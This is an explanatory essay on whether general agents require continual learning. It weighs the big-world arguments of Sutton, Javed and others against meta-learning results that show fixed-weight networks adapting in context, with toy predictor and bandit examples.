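# Do general agents require continual learning on changing and varied tasks?

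## The hypothesis and the terms needed to judge it

In AI research, an agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A general agent performs adequately on a wide range of tasks, including tasks it was not trained on. Most agents have been specialists. DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it had to train separately on each game, according to the laboratory's paper *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

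Some researchers hold that an agent becomes broadly competent only if it keeps learning while the tasks it meets vary in meaning and change over time. This is a much stronger claim than that practice on many tasks can help, which hardly anyone disputes. It means that without such learning, an agent either never develops general ability or loses it.

The question matters now because language models generally stop changing internally before their developers release them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must update its approximations continuously. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as having some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Someone could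 agree with him about the difficulty and still think a general agent needs continual learning. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* disputes the need itself, arguing that an unchanging model with long inputs, good retrieval and external memory may suffice for any practical purpose.

### Agents, tasks and weights

The maker of a household robot might train it by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The robot tries something and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the robot so that actions that earned reward become more likely. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into what it does. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

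Training is the period in which the algorithm changes the weights. Deployment is the period of use, when the robot works in somebody's home and its weights usually stay fixed. A robot with fixed weights can still adapt. For example, it may detect that the left-hand tap runs hot and act on that for the rest of the day. Researchers call it in-context learning when a system adapts using its current input or memory, without changing its weights.

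A task distribution is the set of tasks the robot may get and the probability of each, such as laundry half the time, dishes a third of the time, and plants the rest. A distribution shift is a change in those tasks or their probabilities. Domain randomisation is training on tasks that a fixed generator draws at random. A curriculum is a rule that decides which tasks the agent trains on at each stage.

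Training on one task can affect performance on another. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for these effects. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on new tasks, as when a robot learns to fold shirts faster because it can already fold sheets. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on old tasks. If learning to iron makes the robot worse at folding, backward transfer is negative and the robot has begun to forget how to fold.

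Most reinforcement learning research assumes a world that does not change, as Ring (2005) observed in *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*. In the textbook model, the rules linking actions to consequences stay the same and situations can recur without limit. The best policy therefore remains the best, and an agent that has found it gains nothing by learning further. Anyone who thinks learning must never stop has to either reject this model of the world or suppose that some limit on the agent keeps it from ever finding the best policy.

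### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis combines three claims, any one of which could be true even if the other two were false. The variety claim is that the tasks must differ in meaning. The shift claim is that the task distribution must change while the agent learns. The never-stop claim is that the agent must never stop learning.

Suppose one robot trains on a fixed random mix of ten thousand different chores and can cope with homes it has never seen, while another trains only on laundry and can do nothing else. In this case, the first robot needed varied tasks to become general, even though the mix never changed and the robot stopped learning before it left the factory.

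Suppose instead that a robot can learn all the handling skill that other chores require just by clearing tables. But if it starts with a crowded table, it never earns a reward and so never improves. Its maker has to start it with a single cup and add dishes as it gets better. In this case, only the shift claim holds.

In another hypothetical case, a robot has learned from one unchanging routine and arrives competent at every chore in the house. Over the years the family replaces its appliances and takes up new habits, and the robot can keep up only if it continues learning. The never-stop claim is true here, but the robot gained its initial competence without varied or changing training tasks.

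"Varied in meaning" needs some care, since a generator can produce a billion kitchens that differ only in the colour of the tiles. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three things that developers can multiply. They can collect more recordings of the same chore, set new goals in the same kitchen, or build kitchens with different rules, where the controls work differently or the same action has another result. Zhang and colleagues argue that generalisation to unseen environments requires the new rules, because more recordings and goals mainly strengthen competence under the old ones. This is the variety claim in its current form. To decide whether two environments E and E′ really differ, they propose the measure

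$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi}\, D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\; P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

Here z₁:H is the record of observations, actions and feedback over H steps, π is a way of acting from a chosen class, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If d is zero, no way of acting in that class reveals a difference. The measure excludes differences in code that don't affect the record. But repainting a kitchen changes the observations and can make d greater than zero, so d alone does not distinguish meaningful changes from superficial ones.

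Banyan, a simulated world that Seth and colleagues built, offers a sharper criterion, by which tasks differ meaningfully when their solutions have different structures. In each task, the agent makes a goal object by combining and transforming other objects. A new floor plan changes the agent's route, and new objects in the same recipe leave the structure of the solution intact. A recipe with a different structure changes which intermediate objects the agent must make and in what order.

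Counting environments doesn't show how varied an agent's tasks are, because a single world can hold a great deal of variety. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) asks whether a person has lived through a set of different learning environments or a single complex one, and suggests that the difference may be only semantic.

The boundaries of the never-stop claim are also unclear. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that trains a new network from scratch at the end of each month, using the preceding twelve months of data, and lets that network make the next month's decisions. The agent as a whole never stops learning, even though each of its networks does. Memory raises a similar problem. The essay *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A written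 log would fix this without changing the robot's weights, but it is much less likely to teach the robot a new way to move its hands. Continual learning in the broad sense includes both keeping a log and updating weights, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

How fast an agent learns is also a separate question from whether it must keep learning, since a machine could learn each new job as fast as a person does and still eventually have learned enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people quickly learn to operate robots by remote control, whereas developers must go into a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes. He concludes that current models lack the "core of learning" that AGI (artificial general intelligence) must have.

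### Generality, and what would refute each claim

No agent is good at everything, so generality makes sense only relative to a stated set of tasks. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) defines model A as more general than model B on a task set if A performs above a threshold on more of the tasks than B does and at least matches B on the other tasks where B meets the threshold. The threshold might be the performance of a minimally workable solution.

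Under this definition, an agent that is worse than another at even one task cannot be more general, however many other tasks it can do. If robot A can do eighty chores out of a hundred, including folding, and robot B can only fold but does it better than A, neither is more general than the other. A looser version, in which A need only pass every task that B passes, avoids this result and is enough for most comparisons. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) instead sets the goal as a single policy with high expected reward across diverse environments and tasks. This kind of average would put A far ahead, but an agent can also score well on it by excelling at most chores while failing a few completely.

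Jiang and colleagues then claim that open-ended exploration, an unending search for new challenges, is strictly necessary. They write that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if facilitated by open-ended exploration". Much of this follows from how they equate general intelligence with a system that shows continual improvement in relative generality, since a system that has to keep improving cannot stop learning. On a finite list of tasks, such improvement ends once the agent passes them all. Their supporting argument is also weaker than their conclusion. They reason that an agent that explores less thoroughly cannot be expected to gain more capabilities than one that explores more. That may well be so, but the agent that explores less could still gain enough capabilities to count as general by an ordinary standard.

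Their running example, a virtual assistant that handles anything a person can do digitally, illustrates another distinction, between being general and staying general. If the assistant were trained once on a static dataset, it would soon fall behind world events and new products. This supports the view that an agent must keep learning to stay general, but it gives no reason to think the assistant could not have been general when it was released. They also claim that some methods are helpful rather than necessary, for instance that tailoring the order of training data can make learning much more efficient.

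Showing that a shifting task mix helps requires different evidence from showing that it is necessary. Shift helps if agents trained on a shifting mix outperform agents trained on a fixed mix with the same amount of computing. No experiment can show that shift is necessary, because it would have to rule out every fixed mix, every network and every larger budget. However, a single agent that succeeds without shift would show that it is not necessary.

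| Claim | What would refute it as a condition for general ability to arise | What would refute it as a condition for general ability to last |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | An agent that trains on one narrow kind of task and passes many unlike it | An agent that keeps its breadth while its later learning covers only a few kinds of task |
| Shift | An agent that trains on a fixed task mix and passes a wide range of unseen tasks | An agent that stays competent although the mix it learns from never changes |
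| Never-stop | An agent that passes a wide range of unseen tasks with its weights fixed | An agent with fixed weights that still copes, years later, with tasks that did not exist when training ended |

The bottom right-hand cell needs a further condition. An agent that copes by reading notes it has made since training refutes the need for continual changes to weights, but not the need for continual learning in the broad sense.

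### From lifelong learning to XLand

The early work made modest claims. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind", each skill building on those before it. Ring's agent, CHILD, solved complicated tasks and then learned similar but harder ones faster. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, called the transfer of knowledge between tasks "essential" only for robots that are to learn control in complex settings within moderate learning times, so their claim was about how quickly robots can learn.

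In a small experiment from the same period, experience with related tasks helped most when training data were scarce. Thrun, in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, trained programs to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses using one picture of each. Some programs could also use a hundred pictures of each of five other objects, such as a hammer and a book. Programs without those extra pictures classified about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly, where guessing gives 50. Most of the programs with them reached about 75 per cent, although one reached only 62. With twenty training pictures the gap was smaller, as an ordinary neural network scored 88.4 per cent and the best transfer method 90.8. The programs had the pictures of all five other objects available at once, so the result is evidence about variety but provides little evidence about shift. Thrun also said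 that the benefit depends on the tasks being suitably related.

Clune turned the idea into a research programme for building general intelligence. An "AI-generating algorithm" would learn the design of its networks, learn its own learning rules, and generate the environments in which its agents train. Clune argues for variety by pointing to the limits of self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself. No amount of self-play at Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that writes poetry or does science, because the surrounding world never changes. Clune is more cautious about the order of environments, writing that drawing even the right ones at random would be too inefficient, "if it worked at all". Clune's main evidence that the approach can work is biological evolution, which produced the human mind from simple beginnings. That one success doesn't show that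 other routes would fail.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) makes all three claims in one sentence. It describes DeepMind's work with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates both the terrain and the games. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed across XLand's vast range of tasks, and that changing the tasks and objectives during training "such that the agent never stops learning" led to consistent progress. In the main tests, however, the finished agent played unfamiliar games without further training. "Never stops" therefore refers to the training period, and the agent's success with fixed weights counts against any need for learning to continue afterwards, at least within XLand. Seth and colleagues note that most earlier studies of task diversity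 also tested agents with fixed weights, which left open how variety affects an agent that must keep learning through repeated shifts.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) offers a useful way to frame the disagreement. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training tasks. Ngo asks how much lower that error is for generally intelligent networks than for narrow ones, and whether training leads to the generally intelligent ones or gets stuck before reaching them. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments strongly reward general intelligence and offer training a favourable route to it. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks.

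Ngo gives several reasons to take hard paths seriously. Narrow programs mastered chess, Go and StarCraft, which people once expected to require general intelligence. Training rewards performance on the current task, and researchers have no principled way to reward solving it in ways that carry over to very different tasks. They also can't train on anything near the full range of tasks they care about. Human evolution doesn't prove that an undesigned environment is enough, because any creatures able to ask the question must have evolved in an environment that worked, however unusual it was. Ngo doubts that most other animals would reach advanced mathematics even in a hundred million years if they had as many neurons as humans without needing extra weight or energy.

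In reply, the writer Gwern objected that a lack of environments was not what held researchers back. The obstacle in Go had never been the lack of a simulator, and collecting the text was not the hard part of building GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ngo answered that progress on existing tasks is little evidence of how much faster better-chosen tasks would lead to general intelligence. Another commenter argued that GPT-3 had picked up a wide array of human-like concepts just by predicting human text, so perhaps its environment was already adequate and its architecture was at fault. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 made environments seem less important than before but doubted that it could reason, a doubt that no longer holds for later models.

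If easy paths are common, a large fixed body of data may be enough for general ability to arise, and the shift claim is doubtful. If they are rare, training needs special features. Varied or shifting tasks are candidates, as are others that Ngo lists, such as realistic simulation and particular kinds of human feedback. Even then, the variety claim would not establish that varied tasks are sufficient, since Ngo allows that a rich collection of tasks may produce only narrow skills. Both hypotheses concern how an agent becomes generally intelligent. A generally intelligent agent may still have to keep learning if its world changes or contains more than its network can store.

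## The argument that an agent smaller than its world must keep learning

One reason to think a general agent can never stop learning is that its world contains far more than it can store. Javed and Sutton call this the big world hypothesis. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal policy or the optimal value function. (A value function forecasts how much reward will follow from each situation.) Javed and Sutton published a fuller statement in 2024. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the claim that an agent in a big world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one as new experience comes in.

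The premise that an agent is smaller than its world is hard to dispute. A household robot's computer cannot hold a complete description of the house, let alone the street outside. But a small, fixed rule can be enough to act well in a complex world. The weather is far more complex than a thermostat, yet the rule "heat below nineteen degrees" fits inside the thermostat and may never need revising. The best fixed solution is too large for the agent to store only when good behaviour depends on a great many of the world's details.

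Whether updating helps an agent with limited capacity also depends on the order of its situations. It helps when similar situations come in long stretches, so that what the agent has just learned applies to what comes next. A robot that spends all morning in the kitchen can devote its capacity to kitchens, then readjust when it goes out to the garden. If its jobs came in random order, adjusting to the last one would help little with the next.

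### A predictor with room for one number

Suppose a predictor can store only one number, its current guess. It spends 100 steps in a place where the right answer is 1, then 100 steps in a place where the right answer is 0, and keeps alternating. The best fixed guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at every step and so has a mean squared error of 0.25.

Now let the predictor move its guess p a tenth of the way towards each answer y that it sees:

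$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,(y-p)$$

Just after a change of place, the guess is wrong by almost 1. Each step then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the squared errors are about 1, 0.81, 0.66 and so on. They add up to about 5.3 over the hundred steps. The mean squared error is therefore about 0.053, roughly a fifth of that of the fixed guess.

An agent that can see which place it is in and can store both answers does better still. Once it has learned them, its error is 0 and it has nothing left to learn. The one-number predictor had to keep adjusting because it could neither see where it was nor store an answer for each place.

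The result also depends on the order of events. Every column in the table below has the same two places in equal proportion, and the entries are long-run mean squared errors.

| Predictor | Place changes every 100 steps | Place changes every 10 steps | Place is random at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moves a tenth of the way to each answer | 0.053 | 0.254 | 0.263 |
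| Repeats the last answer | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sees the place and stores both answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With changes every ten steps, the slowly adjusting predictor is already slightly worse than the fixed guess, because most of the time it is still adjusting to the last change. Repeating the last answer works very well when changes are rare and badly when they are random. This predictor's rule never changes, only the answer it remembers, so whether it "keeps learning" depends on whether updating a memory counts as learning.

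### Tracking in a world whose rules stay the same

Tracking means following the best current answer instead of converging permanently on one answer. It is most obviously useful in a changing world, but Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that it can also help in a stationary world, where the rules stay the same.

A simple example is the Black and White problem, in which an agent wanders at random and predicts which of two colours it will see next. The colours never move, but the agent tends to remain among positions of one colour for a while, so its recent observations are a good guide to the next one. Tracking, which means continually updating the prediction from recent observations, can therefore outperform any algorithm that converges on a fixed prediction.

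Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage in computer Go using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each forecast towards the next one. The rules of Go are fixed, but a program with a compact formula for judging positions has to compromise among all the positions that could arise. Continuing to adjust the formula lets the program fit it to the game in progress.

AlphaZero later reached championship level at Go without changing its weights during a match, using a much larger network and a search through possible moves. Tracking might have made it even stronger. How much a program gains from tracking depends on its memory and computing power as well as on the world.

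Continued learning may also let the agent get better at learning. Sutton and colleagues applied an algorithm that adjusts the step size, the fraction by which a learner moves towards each new answer. In the Black and White problem, this had a large long-term effect on performance. The effect was small in a comparable problem where the learner converges, because there the step size mostly affects how soon the learner reaches the same answer.

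The idea reappears in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research agenda that Sutton co-wrote. An agent that slows its learning about stable parts of its environment can speed up again when those parts begin to change. The plan also adopts a principle of temporal uniformity, which means treating every moment alike, with no special training period. It describes the principle as "partly a constraint on what we research and partly a discipline". This gives a research group a reason to work on agents that never stop learning, but it is not evidence that agents trained in a separate phase cannot be general.

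### When the best agents never stop

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), set out to define the problems in which an agent should learn forever. They begin with a basis, which is a set of ways of acting that the designer treats as the available fixed solutions. For a neural network, each setting of the weights could be one element of the basis. Learning then amounts to switching between elements in response to experience. An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one element from then on. A problem calls for continual reinforcement learning when

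$$\text{every } \lambda^{*}\in\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} v(\lambda,e)\ \text{ never reaches }\ \Lambda_B$$

Here Λ is the set of agents the designer could build, v(λ, e) is the performance of agent λ in environment e, and Λ_B is the basis. Put simply, all the best agents keep switching forever.

Abel and colleagues illustrated the argument with an environment made of ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step, the environment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching to another world, and the agent was not told which one was active. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. One version kept its step size at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising. No single policy in the basis suited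 all ten worlds, so an agent that settled on one was bound to do badly after a switch.

They also prove that in any problem of this kind, no element of the basis is optimal, and that changing only the basis can turn a continual learning problem into an ordinary one. In the one-number example, suppose the basis contains only constant guesses. The best predictor then has to alternate between 1 and 0 forever, so it counts as never ceasing to learn. If the basis also contains the rule "guess 1 for a hundred steps, then 0 for a hundred", a predictor that behaves identically has settled on a single element from the start.

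Abel and colleagues reply that designers do not choose a basis arbitrarily, because available computing power limits the networks they can build. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves open what a real agent's basis should contain. With its weights fixed, a network that can consult a long record of its past can act in many more ways than a network that sees only the present. The same stream of tasks could therefore require endless weight changes in the second network and none in the first. A definition also cannot establish that kitchens or offices are continual learning problems.

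### Limits on computation and memory

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put the agent's limits directly into its objective. The agent should maximise its average reward over an unlimited future:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_n]}{n}\quad\text{subject to a limit on computation per step}$$

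R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and π is the agent's policy. Kumar and colleagues define the agent state as everything the agent carries from one step to the next, including weights and stored data. In most of their analysis, it can contain at most C units of information.

For prediction tasks, they prove that an agent's state can improve on an uninformed guess by at most the amount of information it contains, with both measured in the same units. This makes the premise about storage exact. An agent with a small state can know only a little about what comes next, however long it has been learning.

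In one example, the world produces a string of ones and zeros, and at each step the bit flips with some unknown probability p. An agent with unlimited memory can keep improving its estimate of p until it does as well as an agent that knew p from the start. An agent with room for only one bit cannot store an estimate of p. It can at best remember the latest bit and predict the next one using the average value that p was likely to have. Its regret, the gap between its score and that of an agent that knows p, never disappears.

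Kumar and colleagues describe the one-bit agent as pursuing a target that keeps changing, because it takes in a new bit at every step. But the agent's rules for updating its memory and for turning that memory into a prediction stay the same. A neural network could implement both rules with fixed weights. The example supports continual learning in the broad sense, but gives no reason to think that weights must keep changing.

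In this framework, a stationary world can appear to change to an agent that cannot remember enough of it. Kumar and colleagues give an extreme case, citing an estimate that the whole universe can be specified with at most about 10¹²⁰ units of information. An agent that retained everything relevant it observed would be guaranteed to run out of things to learn, but only after an astronomically long time. Any agent that could exist would always have something left to learn. How much this matters for ordinary work is a separate question.

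Since only future reward counts toward the objective, an agent loses nothing by forgetting a skill it will never need again. It loses little by forgetting a skill it will need, if it can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but relearns it at the start of a year-long project. An agent could therefore do very well by this objective while being ready for only a few tasks at any given moment.

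In a later paper, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define what it means for a world to be nonstationary relative to a particular agent:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{I}\big(X_{t+1};\,X_{t+2:\infty}\mid U_t\big)>0$$

X stands for the observations, U for the agent state, and the quantity on the left measures how much new information the next observation would give the agent about the later future. If it stays above zero, new observations keep providing useful information. An agent that has stopped learning misses that information, and the paper proves that the agent's predictions are worse as a result.

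Even so, the agent might not do better by learning. When its memory is full, it has to discard something old to take in something new, and the old information might have been just as useful. Kumar and colleagues accept that if all of history is equally informative about the future, the best bounded agent may converge even though the world is nonstationary relative to it. They consider such worlds unrealistic, so they require that simulators be designed so the best bounded agent never stops learning. The need for endless learning in their framework therefore comes partly from a condition they impose on the environment.

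Their other requirement is that extra capacity should always bring a substantial improvement. In the simplest such world, an agent with ten times the capacity has a tenth of the error. They illustrate this with Rule 110, a row of cells that change according to their neighbours and can in principle carry out any computation. The agent sees only part of the row and must predict what it will see next. In their tests, deeper networks had lower error, in roughly the pattern the requirement calls for. The requirement implies that an agent can always gain by growing, but not that a small agent that keeps learning will beat a much larger one that has stopped.

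### An agent inside its environment

Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent inside the environment, so the environment is necessarily larger than the agent. This is how they answer the natural objection that a designer could remove the limit in these results by building a bigger agent.

The idea has a precedent in *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI. To model its environment in full detail, an agent that is part of that environment would also have to model itself. Its self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else. This rules out a perfect model of the world, but people manage a wide range of tasks without one.

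Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the environment can run any computation and that each small part of it changes according to the same local rule. Conway's Game of Life meets both assumptions. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite pattern of cells that receives inputs, changes internally and produces outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the pattern interacts with its surroundings only through its inputs and outputs, this setup is equivalent to the usual one in reinforcement learning, where an agent sees part of a larger world. They also prove that the size of the agent's internal state always limits what it can do, no matter how much capacity is added.

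This supports the premise that the world is bigger than the agent. The conclusion that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal also depends on the goal the paper gives the agent, called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but can still be predicted from its past experience. The experiments measure this as how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a baseline that stops learning, so an agent that stops has no such advantage. The conclusion therefore nearly follows from this definition of success, and it does not automatically carry over to goals such as cooking, coding or looking after a house.

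Their experiments also show that continuing to learn is difficult even when the goal directly rewards it. Ordinary nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, a problem related to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew.

### How Sutton and Javed apply the argument

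Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, they eventually aim to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning while using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. Sutton and Javed were also among the organisers of a meeting in Montreal in August 2026. In *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, Lewandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues invited work for the meeting on agents that observe only a small part of their world, in the hope of enabling agents to learn while in use.

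In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton regards learning and having a goal as central parts of the mind, and objects to treating learning as a special phase before use. Sutton says that "all learning is continual", and that the term "continual learning" became necessary only because the field had adopted a strange way of thinking. This describes animals reasonably well, but it does little to resolve the question for machines, because a language model plainly acquires abilities during training and keeps them afterwards, whatever the process is called. The estimate of a quarter is a judgement about what intelligence consists of, and someone who defines general ability by the range of tasks an agent can do need not share it.

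Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data, meaning training data that programs generate, "a big mistake". The big world hypothesis suggests that this is because a simulator is far simpler than the world, so an agent that learns only from a simulator will meet much that the simulator left out. This is a good argument against relying on simulation alone. But a robot's own experience also covers only a tiny part of the world, so an agent that learns from real life must generalise as well. The robot's experience does come from the house where it will be working tomorrow, which helps most with staying competent in one place and less clearly with becoming competent in many.

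Their programme also depends on solving a practical problem. An agent loses old skills if it adapts to its current situation by overwriting what it knew. Sutton considers such forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm for keeping networks able to learn. If he is right, this removes an obstacle to agents that never stop learning, but it does not make such agents necessary.

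### Whether broad ability could come first

The theory gives good support to the claim that an agent will usually do better by continuing to adapt if it cannot store an adequate solution to everything it will meet and recent experience is a good guide to what comes next. But most of the formal results show only that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best achievable score. That is not enough to show that a general agent requires continual learning, since an agent can be general without being optimal. In the one-number example, if any error below 0.3 counted as adequate, the predictor that always guesses 0.5 would pass.

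Kumar and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a version of the argument that applies to adequate performance. Suppose an agent can hold far less information than it needs to bring its error down to a tolerable level across everything it may encounter. It cannot succeed by accumulating knowledge, but it may still succeed by holding, at each moment, only what will be useful soon. If it stopped learning, it would fail at some of its tasks by any reasonable standard. Whether real agents are in this position depends on how their capacity compares with the demands of a stated set of tasks. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that capacity in this sense is hard to measure outside simple mathematical cases.

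Even an agent in this position might not have to change its weights. Kumar and colleagues note that a limit on computation does not by itself limit storage, because an agent could keep its whole history and consult only a small part of it at each step. A household robot with fixed weights could look up the manual for a new oven when it needs it, then clear the manual from its working memory. This would work for facts and instructions, but it might not work for a new hand movement if the robot's existing weights cannot produce the movement from anything it reads.

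Tracking can also make an agent narrower. After a hundred steps where the answer is 1, the adjusting predictor's guess is almost 1. If it is then tested on both places without time to adapt, its squared error is close to 0 in one and close to 1 in the other, for a mean of about 0.5. The fixed guess has a mean squared error of 0.25 on the same test. The adjusting predictor has the lower error over its lifetime because it is tested only on the place where it currently is. How much tracking helps an agent do well across many tasks depends on how much time it gets to adjust to each one.

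The results also provide little evidence about how an agent becomes capable, because they compare the long-run performance of agents that keep learning with that of agents that settle. They are consistent with an agent that acquires broad ability during a finite period of training and falls behind only later, as its world changes. That training could even produce the rule by which the agent adapts. The instruction "move a tenth of the way towards each new answer" stays the same however often the predictor's guess changes, so a network could learn such a rule once and then apply it with fixed weights. Language models already perform a wide range of tasks with fixed weights, so the claim that breadth requires endless weight changes needs support beyond the fact that the world is larger than the agent.

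## The argument that a fixed but varied set of tasks can be enough

The main theoretical objection to the shift and never-stop claims is that a changing world can also be described as an unchanging one. Suppose a household robot cooks in spring, gardens in summer and clears snow in winter. Its task distribution shifts from day to day. But if its maker treats a whole year as one long task and can simulate thousands of different years, the distribution of years is fixed, even though each year contains changes. A robot trained on enough of these years could learn to detect changes and respond to them. It could then keep doing so with fixed weights, as long as it can remember what has happened so far that year.

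In meta-learning, or learning to learn, an algorithm slowly adjusts a network's weights across many tasks during training, until the network can adapt to each new task by in-context learning.

If this argument is right, the tasks would still need to be varied, because the generator has to produce many different years. But the generator wouldn't have to change during training, and the weights wouldn't have to change afterwards.

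### A bandit whose better arm switches

A bandit is a gambling machine with several arms, each of which pays out with a probability the player doesn't know. Suppose there are two arms, one paying 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Before each new pull, there is a one-in-twenty chance that they swap. Let b be the probability, given what the player has seen, that the left arm is currently the better one. If the player pulls the left arm and wins, Bayes' rule for updating probabilities gives

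$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b+0.2\,(1-b)}$$

After a loss, 0.2 and 0.8 change places. The player then allows for a possible swap:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b' + 0.05\,(1-b')$$

If b starts at 0.5, a win on the left arm raises it to 0.77 and a second win raises it to 0.89. A loss then lowers it to 0.65 and another lowers it to 0.33, so the player moves to the right arm. Because the arms may swap, b never rises above about 0.93, and two losses in a row are enough to make the player switch after any winning streak. If the arms never swapped, the player would need eleven losses to switch after ten wins.

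Like the one-number predictor's rule, these formulas never change, so a network with fixed weights and enough memory to hold b could apply them.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed that training can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone programming the formulas. They used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and gave it its last action and reward as inputs. In one experiment, the two arms' payout probabilities changed rarely in some 100-step episodes and often in others. The rewards were the network's only information about which kind of episode it was in.

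After training, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights. The network then had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms, although one of these assumed a single rate of change for all episodes. It also beat a rule that moves its estimates by a fixed fraction after each reward, even when that fraction was set to its best value. The network's choices were consistent with larger adjustments in episodes where the odds changed quickly. Sutton and colleagues had presented tuning the size of these adjustments as a benefit of continued learning, but this network could do it with fixed weights.

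The same method also worked with images. In each episode, the network chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar images, one of which always earned a reward. A successful network picked the rewarded image from the second trial onwards, even with images it had never seen in training. However, even with the better of two network designs and its best settings, only 43 per cent of training runs reached the top level of performance, so a network that can learn this strategy may still fail to do so.

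### Why training can lead to Bayesian inference

Training can lead a network towards Bayes' rule even if nobody tells it what the tasks are. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, explain this for a network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Training picks each task τ with probability ψ(τ) and generates a sequence x from it. Across all tasks, the probability of a sequence is

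$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\tau}\psi(\tau)\,\tau(x)$$

The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the network assigns probabilities ρ, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right]=D_{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\ \ge 0$$

This excess is zero only when ρ equals ξ, so the best predictor is a weighted mixture of all the training tasks. As a sequence continues, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of tasks that gave it low probability. A network that minimises its loss therefore has to behave as if it were working out which task it is in.

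Genewein and colleagues tested this on sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed at unannounced moments. They counted each sequence, including its changes, as one task, just as the robot's maker counted each year. With the best of ten random starting points, most of the networks they tried, including transformers, the type of network behind language models, came very close to the exact Bayesian algorithm on new sequences. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar match on prediction and bandit tasks. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on billions of simulated tasks, also adapts to new tasks without changing its weights.

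The result holds only if some setting of the weights can produce the best predictor and training finds that setting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also states these two conditions. Even when both hold, the predictor is optimal only on average over the training distribution.

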